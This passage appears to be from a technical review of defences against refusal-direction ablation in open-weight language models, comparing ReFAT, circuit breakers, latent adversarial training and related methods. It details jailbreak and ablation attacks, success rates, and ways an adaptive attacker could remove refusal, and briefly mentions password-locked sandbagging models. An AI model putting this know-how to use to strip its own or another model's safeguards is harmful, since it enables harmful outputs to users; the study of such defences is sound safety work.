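ReFAT has the lowest rate on every model, by a wide margin. Refusal training is the most useful comparison because it differs from ReFAT only in not ablating the refusal direction. On Llama 3, refusal training alone lowered the rate by 2.5 points, and ablation during training lowered it by a further 40.4. The corresponding reductions were 15.6 and 48.9 points on Mistral, and 48.6 and 25.4 on Gemma. Gemma had the largest total drop, from 92.8 to 18.8, but about two-thirds of it would have come from showing the model more refusals, so it is weaker evidence for ReFAT than the smaller drop on Llama 3.

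Yu and colleagues report a single number for each result in the table, with no variation across training seeds (the random starting conditions of a run). With 400 requests, sampling could move a rate near 50% by about 5 points in either direction, so even Gemma's 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of requests. The variation between training runs is unknown, so CAT's result on Gemma, 20 points worse than plain refusal training, could be due to the method or to one unlucky run.

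ReFAT's lead is much smaller against jailbreak prompts, the attacks it was meant to stop. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 13.3% of the time against ReFAT, 11.8% against CAT and 9.06% against LAT. PAIR succeeded 11.5% of the time against ReFAT, 16.1% against CAT and 20.7% against LAT. On Mistral, ReFAT cut the success rate of HumanJailbreaks from 72.9% to 6.5%, but refusal training alone had already cut it to 15.3%. ReFAT therefore performs about as well against prompts as the methods that need more compute, and it is clearly better only against the attack that most resembles its own training.

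The LAT model held up well against GCG, but RFA still succeeded against it 45% of the time. Robustness to one kind of disturbance to the activations did not carry over to another. The comparison is not quite even, because Yu and colleagues tested a LAT model that other researchers had released instead of training one on their own data.

Tuning may also have favoured ReFAT somewhat. Yu and colleagues chose its ablation probability and layers by testing several values on 40 AdvBench requests, but kept the default settings for R2D2 and CAT after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse. This difference could matter where the methods are a few points apart, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points or more on Llama 3.

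Sample replies under RFA suggest that the low rates reflect refusals rather than incoherent text. Asked for instructions on identity theft, the original Llama 3 began "A sneaky question!" and went on to list steps. The ReFAT model began in a similar tone, with "The old 'don't do this' alert!", but then declined, so ablation evidently still changed how it opened its reply. These are a few selected examples, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how often the defended model remained coherent under the attack.

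### Costs and known failures

ReFAT had little effect on ordinary performance:

| Model | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after | XSTest compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.9, 65.2 | 7.24, 6.98 | 97.2%, 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.9, 58.2 | 7.02, 6.94 | 92.4%, 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 52.0, 52.4 | 6.60, 6.53 | 89.2%, 88.7% |

The only noticeable loss is in Mistral's XSTest score, which fell to 88.4%. Refusal training produced the same score, so the ablation probably did not cause the drop. XSTest scores may be too high for every defence that Yu and colleagues trained, because the training data included 150 XSTest prompts. Yu and colleagues also checked for over-refusal on 5,700 MMLU questions. The ReFAT version of Llama 3 refused none of them, the Mistral version refused two and the Gemma version refused six.

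All these scores are for the defended model before any attack. The experiments do not measure how well the model would work after a weight edit.

ReFAT adds little computation to ordinary fine-tuning, which needs one forward pass (computing the output) and one backward pass (computing the gradients) per step. ReFAT needs an average of 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass, because recomputing the directions takes only forward passes. CAT and LAT need 11 of each, and R2D2 needs 2,566 forward and 6 backward. Yu and colleagues say that R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that ratio holds only for forward passes. Counting both kinds, R2D2 needs about 1,030 times as many passes as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT each need about 9 times as many.

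Yu and colleagues also examined GCG prompts that still broke the defended Llama 3, and found that many led the model to respond in unusual language. In one case, the model apologised in Italian and then supplied code for an attack on a website. In another, it explained how to exploit a software flaw in very casual English, calling the user "bro". They suggest that these contexts differ too much from the instructions they used to compute the refusal direction, which were mostly in standard English, and recommend more varied prompts. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining with such prompts. If it is right, ReFAT protects best on text that resembles its training data, and results from a test set in standard English will overstate how well it works in general.

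### Why the results do not settle the question of weight edits

The RFA test closely resembles the training procedure. Both estimate a difference in means at each layer and shift the activations of harmful prompts along it towards the harmless average. A model can pass such a test by learning to handle this particular perturbation. Yu and colleagues never edited a model's weights, and the proof that run-time ablation is equivalent to a weight edit does not apply to an attack that uses a different direction at each layer.

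They also do not state whether they attacked ReFAT models with directions computed from the trained model or from the original. The most natural reading of their definition of RFA is that it uses the activations of the model under attack. If they reused the original directions, the low success rates might only show that training had moved the refusal signal to a different direction. The source of the direction mattered in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), where LAT models resisted directions taken from other models better than models with simpler safety training did, but were more vulnerable to directions taken from their own activations.

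Yu and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the defence. They used the same fixed procedure on every defended model, and did not look for a better direction or try removing several at once. The procedure was not especially strong, since it failed on nearly half the requests to the undefended Llama 3. Yu and colleagues did not try prefilling, which had succeeded far more often on that model in tests by Zou and colleagues, though with different requests and a different judge.

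Brugere and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker should succeed against ReFAT because it leaves harmful and harmless prompts separable and its robustness is tied to the estimate it trained against. An attacker can therefore compute a new direction from other prompts or another part of the model. This account of ReFAT is too simple, because the method keeps replacing its estimate during training. Coalson and Hong object more specifically that training that ablates one direction at a time leaves the model free to fall back on directions it learned earlier. Suppose a model first signals harm along (1, 0), and training with that direction removed leads it to use (0, 1). If the next estimate points mainly along (0, 1), ReFAT stops blocking (1, 0), and the model can rely on it again. The model might end up with two working signals, in which case removing either one would leave refusal intact,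 or it might keep moving a single signal from one direction to another. An attack with one re-estimated direction would fail in the first case and could succeed in the second, and Yu and colleagues' success rates do not distinguish between them.

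## Representation rerouting and whether it relies on a direction

Unlike ReFAT, which is meant to make refusal harder to remove, representation rerouting (RR) is a safeguard for when refusal fails. Zou and colleagues argue that ordinary refusal training leaves a model's harmful abilities intact, so any attack that gets past the refusal can use them.

### How rerouting changes the activations

The method uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safeguards. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, and a copy with trainable low-rank adapters both process each text. The loss depends only on the activations of the two models, not on their next-token predictions.

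Let h be the original model's activation at some token, and h* the adapted model's activation at the same token. The two parts of the loss are:

rerouting loss, on the circuit breaker set = max(0, cosine similarity of h* and h)

retain loss, on the retain set = length of (h* − h)

Suppose that on a piece of harmful text h is (6, 8). The rerouting loss for some possible values of h* is:

| h* | Cosine similarity with (6, 8) | Rerouting loss |
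|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 |
| (12, 16) | 1 | 1 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (8, −6) | 0 | 0 |
| (−6, −8) | −1 | 0 |

Doubling the activation does not reduce the loss, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. The loss reaches zero when the activation is at right angles to h, and taking the maximum with zero removes any reward for turning it further. This is sensible, since an exactly opposite vector would still carry all the original information with its signs reversed. The loss is zero for every vector at right angles to h, whatever its length, and a space of several thousand dimensions has a great many such directions.

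The total loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change during training. At step t of T they are:

weight on rerouting = α(1 − t/2T)

weight on retaining = αt/2T

Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama 3 8B and 5 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 3, the rerouting and retain weights start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and end at 5 and 5. Early training pushes harmful activations away with almost no penalty for changing harmless ones, and later training repairs the side effects. If at the halfway point a harmful activation has moved from (6, 8) to (8, 6), and a harmless one has moved by a distance of 0.5, the total loss is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. The retain loss never has the larger weight, but it can still contribute more to the total, because a distance can be any size while the rerouting loss cannot exceed 1.

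Zou and colleagues computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and added adapters to every linear sub-layer in layers 0 through 20. Both models have 32 layers, so about the last third kept their original weights. Those later layers had learned to turn the original activations into text, and rerouting gives them quite different activations on harmful content, which is probably why the output breaks down. Training ran for 150 steps of 16 examples each and took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

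Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, which complicated the training. A harmful request may put the model into a refusing state, and training would then reroute that state instead of the one that produces harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers to the training data without the requests that had prompted them. This lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also put examples of refusals in the retain set. Without those examples, the success rate fell further, to 0.6%, but the model's general ability suffered. The finished Llama 3 is therefore protected both by the rerouting and by its original refusals, which the training deliberately preserves.

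### The authors' own tests

Zou and colleagues tested each model on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, one of them with no attack. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the replies and checked its verdicts by hand. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for the conditions that matter most here:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with RR | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with RR |
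|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Refusal vector at run time | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

The attack in the second-to-last row, which the paper calls the RepE attack, comes closest to directional ablation. For each model, Zou and colleagues recorded activations on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Separately at each layer, they took the difference within each pair and found the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. They then added scaled copies of the resulting vectors to the outputs of some layers while the model ran. This was the most successful of their attacks on the undefended Llama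 3, so the drop in its success rate from 91.2% to 8.7% is strong evidence that rerouting can withstand an attack that directly targets refusal. The Mistral result is less informative because the original model answered 57.8% of the requests without any attack.

However, adding a vector preserves the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, while ablation removes it. Suppose harmful prompts average 6.4 along this direction and harmless ones 1.4. Subtracting 5 from every prompt gives 1.4 and −3.6, so harmful prompts now average what harmless ones did before, but the gap is still 5. Ablation sets both values to 0. The RepE attack also used a different vector at each layer and skipped many layers, and its principal component need not match the difference in means. The attack therefore cannot substitute for a test of weight orthogonalization, for the same reasons that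 Yu and colleagues' test of ReFAT cannot.

None of the ten conditions removed a refusal direction from the weights, and Brugere and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations also lists no attack of this kind in the original paper.

The input-embedding attack searches for vectors to place beside the prompt's own embeddings, without requiring them to correspond to real words. This is a realistic threat for an open-weight model, since anyone running the model can feed it any vectors they like, though Zou and colleagues describe it as unrealistically strong for language models. They searched only for vectors that would make the model start its response agreeably, and a rerouted model can do that and then become incoherent. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that stronger embedding attacks have since broken circuit breakers.

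The training reduced ordinary performance only slightly. MT-Bench scores went from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral. On 500 harmless requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Zou and colleagues counted refusals by looking for improbable text as well as refusal phrases, because a rerouted model can answer a harmless request with nonsense instead of declining it.

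### Why rerouting might not need refusal

The rerouting loss applies to text in which the harmful answer is already under way, and it has no term for refusal. Some of the examples contain no request that the model could refuse. Zou and colleagues reason that a model must form certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever attack is used. If so, removing the refusal direction is like any other attack that gets the model to start complying. The model would then form the states that training had rerouted, and break down.

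The prefilling results support this account. Prefilling gets past refusal, yet it worked on only 3.3% of requests to the rerouted Llama 3, so whatever stopped the other answers was still working after the model had apparently agreed to help. But prefilling leaves every activation and weight available to the rerouting mechanism, while ablation removes a direction from the whole model. The mechanism could therefore withstand prefilling and still depend on the direction that ablation removes.

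Rerouting also seems to need some feature that distinguishes harmful text from the retain set. The adapters have to move activations on harmful text and leave them alone on the retain set, and a fixed change applied equally to all text could not do both. One of Zou and colleagues' examples suggests that the rerouted model detects harmful text. When they gave the rerouted Mistral the opening of an answer about making an illegal drug, its activations changed sharply while it was still processing that opening. When they disguised the drug's name, the change came only after the model had started generating text.

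#### What kind of feature the recognition could use

A single direction can carry much of the information needed to block attacks. Zou and colleagues trained linear classifiers, which each read only one direction, to distinguish the circuit breaker set from the retain set using the original models' activations. They stopped generation whenever a classifier flagged a token, and set its false-alarm rate to roughly match that of rerouting. Averaged over five conditions on Llama 3, the linear classifier cut attack success from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 6.8% for a small nonlinear classifier and 3.1% for rerouting. On Mistral, the linear classifier cut it from 80.6% to 19.0%, compared with 14.3% for the nonlinear classifier and 11.2% for rerouting. The attackers in these tests did not know about the classifiers, and the results do not show that the adapters read the same direction.

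Another experiment suggests that the feature may not represent harm in general. Zou and colleagues divided their circuit breaker data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Attack success averaged 2.8% when the test category matched the training category and 28.6% when it did not, with a worst case of 80.1%. If every model had responded to the same general harm direction, the protection should have transferred better. But a model trained only on cybercrime can minimize its loss by detecting cybercrime, so training on all categories together might still produce a more general detector. Broader categories did transfer better, and Zou and colleagues found rerouting on Mistral fairly robust to a change of category.

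Even if a model recognises harm along a single direction, that direction might not be the refusal direction. In tests on undefended chat models, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the fixed tokens after the instruction grouped by whether the model would refuse it. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects in a task designed to distinguish the two. If the same separation holds in a rerouted model, an attacker could remove refusal and leave the recognition of harm intact. The token position where the attacker measures the difference in means could then determine which of the two the edit removes.

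### What it would mean to rely on a direction

The recognition step could depend on one direction, with the adapters rerouting an activation when its component along that direction is large. If so, ablating the direction would make the adapters respond to harmful text as they do to harmless text, whose activations the retain loss trained them to preserve. The model would then process the request much as the original model did and, with refusal also removed, give a coherent harmful answer.

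Alternatively, the adapters could recognize harmful content in a complicated way but shift all of its activations in the same direction. The rerouting loss doesn't require this, but it would be an easy way to satisfy the loss. For example, the harmful activations (6, 8, 0) and (8, −6, 0) are at right angles to each other. Adding (0, 0, 100) to both gives (6, 8, 100) and (8, −6, 100). Each now has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with its original value, so the rerouting loss is nearly zero, but the two new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other. Removing the third direction restores both original activations exactly, and the model can finish its harmful answer.

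Zou and colleagues observed that activations often became much longer when rerouting took effect, although the loss does not reward length. Adding one large vector for all harmful content or a different large vector for each kind would produce that pattern, so a plot of lengths cannot distinguish between the two.

The rerouting paper's comparison of losses shows that pushing activations towards a shared target can work in principle. RMU, the unlearning method that rerouting grew out of, pushes all the targeted activations towards one fixed random vector. On Mistral, the RMU loss gave a lower average attack success rate than rerouting, 2.8% against 7.0%, but also a lower MT-Bench score, 7.1 against 7.5. On Llama 3 it failed to converge. Another variant, which drew a new random vector at every step, worked on Llama 3 when all the vector's entries were positive and failed when they were centred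 on zero. Vectors with only positive entries all point in broadly the same direction, so the targets in the successful version had a direction in common.

Training that pushes activations toward a shared target can be vulnerable to ablation. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that ablating directions in RMU models, which are trained this way, recovered much of the knowledge that training had suppressed. Representation rerouting uses a cosine loss with no fixed target, so it may not have the same weakness.

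*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* gives later evidence against a simple shared vector, though in a different setting. It studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In a model with only this password training, a fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After representation rerouting, the same edit recovered −11%, meaning it made performance slightly worse. The rerouted model still had the ability, because it performed almost normally when given the password, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the original password-locked behavior. The paper limits its conclusion to the fixed edits it tested, so a direction estimated another way might work better.

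Alternatively, only the original model's refusal may depend on a direction, while rerouting uses a separate mechanism that ablating any single direction would not disrupt. An attacker could then remove refusal completely and still gain very little, because the model would start to comply and then produce nonsense.

| What depends on the removed direction | Effect of ablation | Expected reply to a harmful request |
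|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmful content | Rerouting does not start | Coherent harmful answer |
| The destination of rerouted activations | Rerouting starts but ablation cancels it | Coherent harmful answer |
| Only the original refusal | Refusal stops and rerouting still works | Incoherent text |

An experimenter cannot use the replies to distinguish the first two rows, but could distinguish them by recording what the adapted layers write before ablation removes anything. If recognition has failed, the layers would write nothing unusual on harmful text. If ablation is cancelling a shared destination, they would still write a large vector.

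All three predictions assume that the edit removes the direction, which is not certain even if the direction is re-estimated. The training data make it hard to predict what activations an attacker would find at the end of a harmful request. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's words as well as the answer, which should change those activations. But for Llama 3, the retain set includes refusals, which should keep them close to their original values.

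### Why coherence is the measurement that matters

Refusals and nonsense both get low harm scores. After an edit to a rerouted model, a refusal means that the edit failed to get past the first protection, so the experiment has not tested the rerouting, whereas nonsense means that refusal is gone and something else stopped the answer. The experimenter needs to know whether the edited model's replies to harmful requests are coherent, as well as whether they are harmful.

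Testing representation rerouting requires full replies. *Reference-Grafting* points out that rerouting corrupts generated text, and that a test which reads only one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, does not trigger that effect. A test of whether the reply opens with "Sure" would have the same problem.

Incoherent replies can also occur because the edit damaged the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports an example in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model without rerouting. An edit based on one estimate of the refusal direction removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the text incoherent. An edit based on another estimate kept the text coherent but reversed only 4% of refusals. If the first edit had been applied to a rerouted model, the incoherence could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the defence.

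Two comparisons would guard against this mistake. The edited rerouted model should still answer harmless requests coherently, and the undefended model, edited the same way, should give coherent harmful answers. If both hold and the rerouted model produces nonsense on harmful requests, rerouting is the likely cause. Even then, the result would apply only to the direction removed, and an attacker who found the direction behind recognition or the shared destination might still get a coherent answer.

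Zou and colleagues say that models under attack commonly begin a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless output, but they do not report how many failed attacks ended that way and how many ended in refusal. Brugere and colleagues give a single coherence figure for each defended model, which does not provide this breakdown.

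## Measurements of where refusal is represented after defensive training

Researchers have to measure activations to find out where in a model refusal came from and what else could have produced it, because the model's replies show only whether an edit removed refusal. Most of the detailed measurements come from undefended models or models with other defences, so they are only indirect evidence about models trained with ReFAT or representation rerouting.

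### Several refusal directions in undefended models

The difference in means gives one direction for each layer and token position, so it cannot show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests but left its answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

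In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the vectors found by search stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, and did less damage. Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 61.1 to 52.8 after ablation of the difference in means, but only to 56.7 after ablation of the vector found by search. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average. Some of the damage from ablation therefore comes from a poor estimate of the direction, not from the loss of refusal.

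Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis vectors with no negative weights. With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). They trained the basis vectors so that any direction in the cone would control refusal, and tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Five isn't a sharp limit, because the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

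#### Representational independence

The basis vectors of a cone might be parts of one mechanism even though they are orthogonal. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered activations.

They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer under study. For example, suppose the activations at some late layer have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with direction B. If ablating direction A reduces this to 0.12, the two directions are not independent. In practice, the search penalised changes in cosine similarity on harmful prompts at the last token, so the independence is approximate.

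Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that were independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each was less effective than the ones before it, but all worked much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional direction they ablated, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means alone. Combining differences in means from several layers did not give this improvement. They also found prompt suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions and broke the model's refusals 36% of the time, so a prompt alone can affect that direction.

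However, they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they generated using the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Having several independent refusal directions does not necessarily make refusal harder to remove. Suppose a model refuses when the signals along two directions add up to more than 8, and each signal is 5. Removing either direction leaves a total of 5, so the model answers. A second model that refuses whenever either signal exceeds 4 would still refuse after losing one, though its directions could be just as independent. The undefended models were closer to the first case, since removing a single direction often stopped refusal, while ReFAT is meant to produce something like the second.

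### Directions that work alike when added but not when removed

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, answer incomplete questions and act as though the model had a body. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

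Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on refusal rates. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones. The style of refusal varied by direction. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it was not human, while others produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

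The directions look similar partly because Joad and colleagues used a strength at which the model refuses nearly everything, which makes any two directions look alike. At weaker settings, they found broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts, although some directions took effect more gradually.

The directions were not interchangeable when removed. The table gives the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused after ablation:

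| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Someone who tested only the 11 separate directions on Gemma might have concluded that the model resists ablation, although it has no special defence. A test of a defended model could lead to the same mistake if its harmful prompts are too narrow. The figures include any reply that isn't a refusal, so they do not show how many replies were harmful. The paper also states that removing its general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but this is hard to reconcile with its figures for Gemma, where removing that direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals. The two results may come from different test sets.

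To explain the pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection. A small group of features recurred across the 11 kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one topic or style. The directions therefore differ in their mix of features but share that small group, which would explain why adding any of them has a similar effect.

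Joad and colleagues' results do not rule out the independent mechanisms that Wollschläger and colleagues describe. All 11 of Joad and colleagues' directions are differences in means, so they could easily overlap, while Wollschläger and colleagues searched specifically for directions that did not interact with the difference in means. The more important result for a defender is that one well-chosen direction was enough to reverse most refusals in all three of Joad and colleagues' models. This result does not establish whether one direction would still be enough after defensive training.

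### What latent adversarial training did to the refusal direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one with further training against perturbations to its token embeddings, and one with latent adversarial training (LAT).

For each version, the researchers recorded activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference within each pair. They then applied singular value decomposition to these differences. This method finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

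| Version of Llama 2 7B | First direction | Second direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

The study concludes that LAT concentrated refusal and made it easier to approximate with a single vector. The figures support the first claim better than the second. The first direction's share of the variation was only about 5 percentage points higher than in the standard model, while the second direction's share quadrupled. The first direction accounted for ten times as much variation as the second in the standard model, but less than three times as much after LAT. LAT seems to have concentrated the differences in two directions rather than one. The decomposition also includes other differences between the paired prompts, such as topic, so it does not measure refusal alone.

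The removal tests are more direct evidence. The researchers computed a difference in means from each version, ablated it at every layer and token, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused:

| Version under attack | Its own direction | Direction from the standard model | Direction from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
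| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model still refused 25.8% of requests after removal of the standard model's refusal direction, but only 16.9% after removal of its own. Testing with only the standard model's direction would have made LAT look more resistant to this attack than it was.

The study also describes the LAT model as more vulnerable to its own direction than the standard model is, but this difference could be due to chance because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9% to 23.9% for the standard model). When the LAT direction was removed from all three versions, the LAT model refused most often. The clearer finding is that the LAT direction worked better as an attack on the other two versions.

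For the model trained with embedding training, removing its own refusal direction was the least effective of the three attacks. It left 38.1% of requests refused, compared with 13.7% for the direction from the LAT model. Re-estimating the direction on the defended model, as is usually advised, is a necessary test of a defence, but it may not be the strongest one. Someone attacking a ReFAT model could also try directions from related models, including the original.

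Latent adversarial training did not move refusal to another depth, since ablation worked best at the same middle layer in all three versions of the model. The results come from one family of small 2023 models, and the study does not report whether repeating the training gives the same results.

### Telling prompts apart and causing refusal

Brugere and colleagues measured how separable harmful and harmless prompts are in Llama 3.2 1B before and after INSEP, their defence, which trains a model to reduce this separation along the difference in means. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

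They compared the difference in means with a whitened direction, which also accounts for how much activations vary within the harmful and harmless groups. Suppose harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0), and that within each group the two coordinates are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Along the difference in means, (3, 1), the averages are 3.2 apart but the standard deviation is 9.5, so the groups overlap heavily. If the values follow a bell curve, the AUC is about 0.59.

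Whitening here divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which gives (0.03, 100). This direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the averages are ten standard deviations apart and the AUC is nearly 1. But if the model's refusal depends on the first coordinate, removing the whitened direction will hardly affect refusal.

The table combines the AUC on held-out prompts with the harm score after removal of each direction:

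| Model | Direction | AUC | Harm score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Difference in means | .997 | .540 |
| Original | Whitened | 1.000 | .395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | .488 | .032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | .999 | .036 |

INSEP reduced the AUC along the difference in means to chance, but the whitened direction still separated the two groups of prompts almost perfectly. Removing the whitened direction still gave a harm score of only .036, so the defended model's refusals did not depend on the direction that best separated the prompts.

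Results from the original model support the same conclusion. The whitened direction separated the groups slightly better than the difference in means did, but removing it raised the harm score less. It also separated them at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Brugere and colleagues infer that it reflects the content of the prompts rather than the decision to refuse. This inference is reasonable, but the direction must be relevant to refusal in the original model, because removing it raised the harm score from about .08 to .395.

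If a classifier can identify harmful prompts from a defended model's activations, the model encodes information about harm. The model needs this information to refuse selectively, so its presence does not show that the defence has failed.

#### How well an attacker can estimate the direction

Brugere and colleagues also computed the difference in means from separate sets of 300 prompts. In the original model, these estimates had an average cosine similarity of .99. After INSEP, the average was between .78 and .82, depending on the layers, and the similarities varied widely. Removing the direction of one estimate from another leaves about 14% of the second estimate's length when their similarity is .99, and 60% when it is .80.

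The estimates became less stable because the average length of the difference in means fell from 5.44 to 0.57 in the later layers, which gave the quirks of individual prompts more influence on its direction. The prompts came from INSEP's own training pool, which could make the defence look more effective than it is. When Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction from an unrelated set of prompts, the AUC rose to .65, but the harm score after removal was still only .033, compared with .489 for the original model.

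The AUC measurements come from one layer and the last prompt token of a one-billion-parameter model, and they do not show where INSEP's remaining refusal signal is. Brugere and colleagues object that ReFAT leaves harmful and harmless prompts separable, but they measured separability only in the original and INSEP models. Separability would make the refusal direction easier to estimate, but a ReFAT model could still refuse through another mechanism after that direction is removed.

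### What remains unmeasured in ReFAT and rerouted models

Published work on ReFAT appears to contain no comparable measurements of the trained models. Yu and colleagues plot activations from the models before ReFAT, and they analyze the effects of training using the models' replies. The published results also don't include a measurement of how far the refusal direction moved during training.

Zou and colleagues compared activations before and after representation rerouting on a few prompts. When they gave Llama 3 8B the opening of a harmful answer, the cosine similarity between the original and rerouted activations began to change sharply at the first layer where they had applied the rerouting loss. There was no substantial change at an earlier layer. They suggest that a classifier could use the change to detect when a circuit breaker has activated.

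This confirms that training altered the activations where it was meant to, but it does not show what happened to the refusal direction. Suppose the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). If training adds (10, −10) to both, they become (14, −5) and (11, −9). Both now have low cosine similarity with their original values, but the difference between them is still (3, 4). Training could also change the difference while leaving most individual activations nearly unchanged. Detecting a change also does not show that removing it would restore the harmful answer, for the same reason that INSEP's whitened direction was a poor target.

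Several explanations of how the two defences work therefore remain untested:

| Missing measurement | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between the old and new refusal directions | Defensive training moves the refusal signal, so the original direction misses it |
| Separability along the re-estimated direction, layer by layer | ReFAT leaves an attacker a clear difference in means to find |
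| Activations in later layers while the direction is ablated | The model recomputes harmfulness and writes it along another direction |
| How much rerouted activations have in common across harmful topics | Rerouting sends harmful content to a shared destination that an edit could remove |

The first measurement compares only the start and end of training, so it would not by itself settle Coalson and Hong's objection that a ReFAT model may return to directions it used earlier in training.

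Some evidence suggests that later layers can recover the refusal signal, but it comes from studies that did not test these defences. Joad and colleagues cite research on refusal features that become active only when earlier features are suppressed. If ReFAT strengthens these backup features, it could make a model robust without much change in its measured refusal direction. Measurements of the intact model alone would miss this, because the backup signal would appear only during the attack.

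## Experiments with training objectives built against weight edits

Several defences published since ReFAT were designed to resist directional edits, either by changing parts of ReFAT's procedure or by replacing it. Some of their developers also trained versions with one component removed. These versions provide useful evidence on why this kind of training succeeds or fails, although most come from people testing their own method.

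### Ablating one fixed direction at random

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which, like ReFAT, trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction. ReFAT keeps recomputing a direction for each layer, while DeepRefusal uses a single direction taken from the model before training. Xie and colleagues selected this direction by checking that ablating it stopped refusals and that adding it caused them. They tried recomputing it during training, but the new estimates were unstable, and it was hard to find one that passed both checks.

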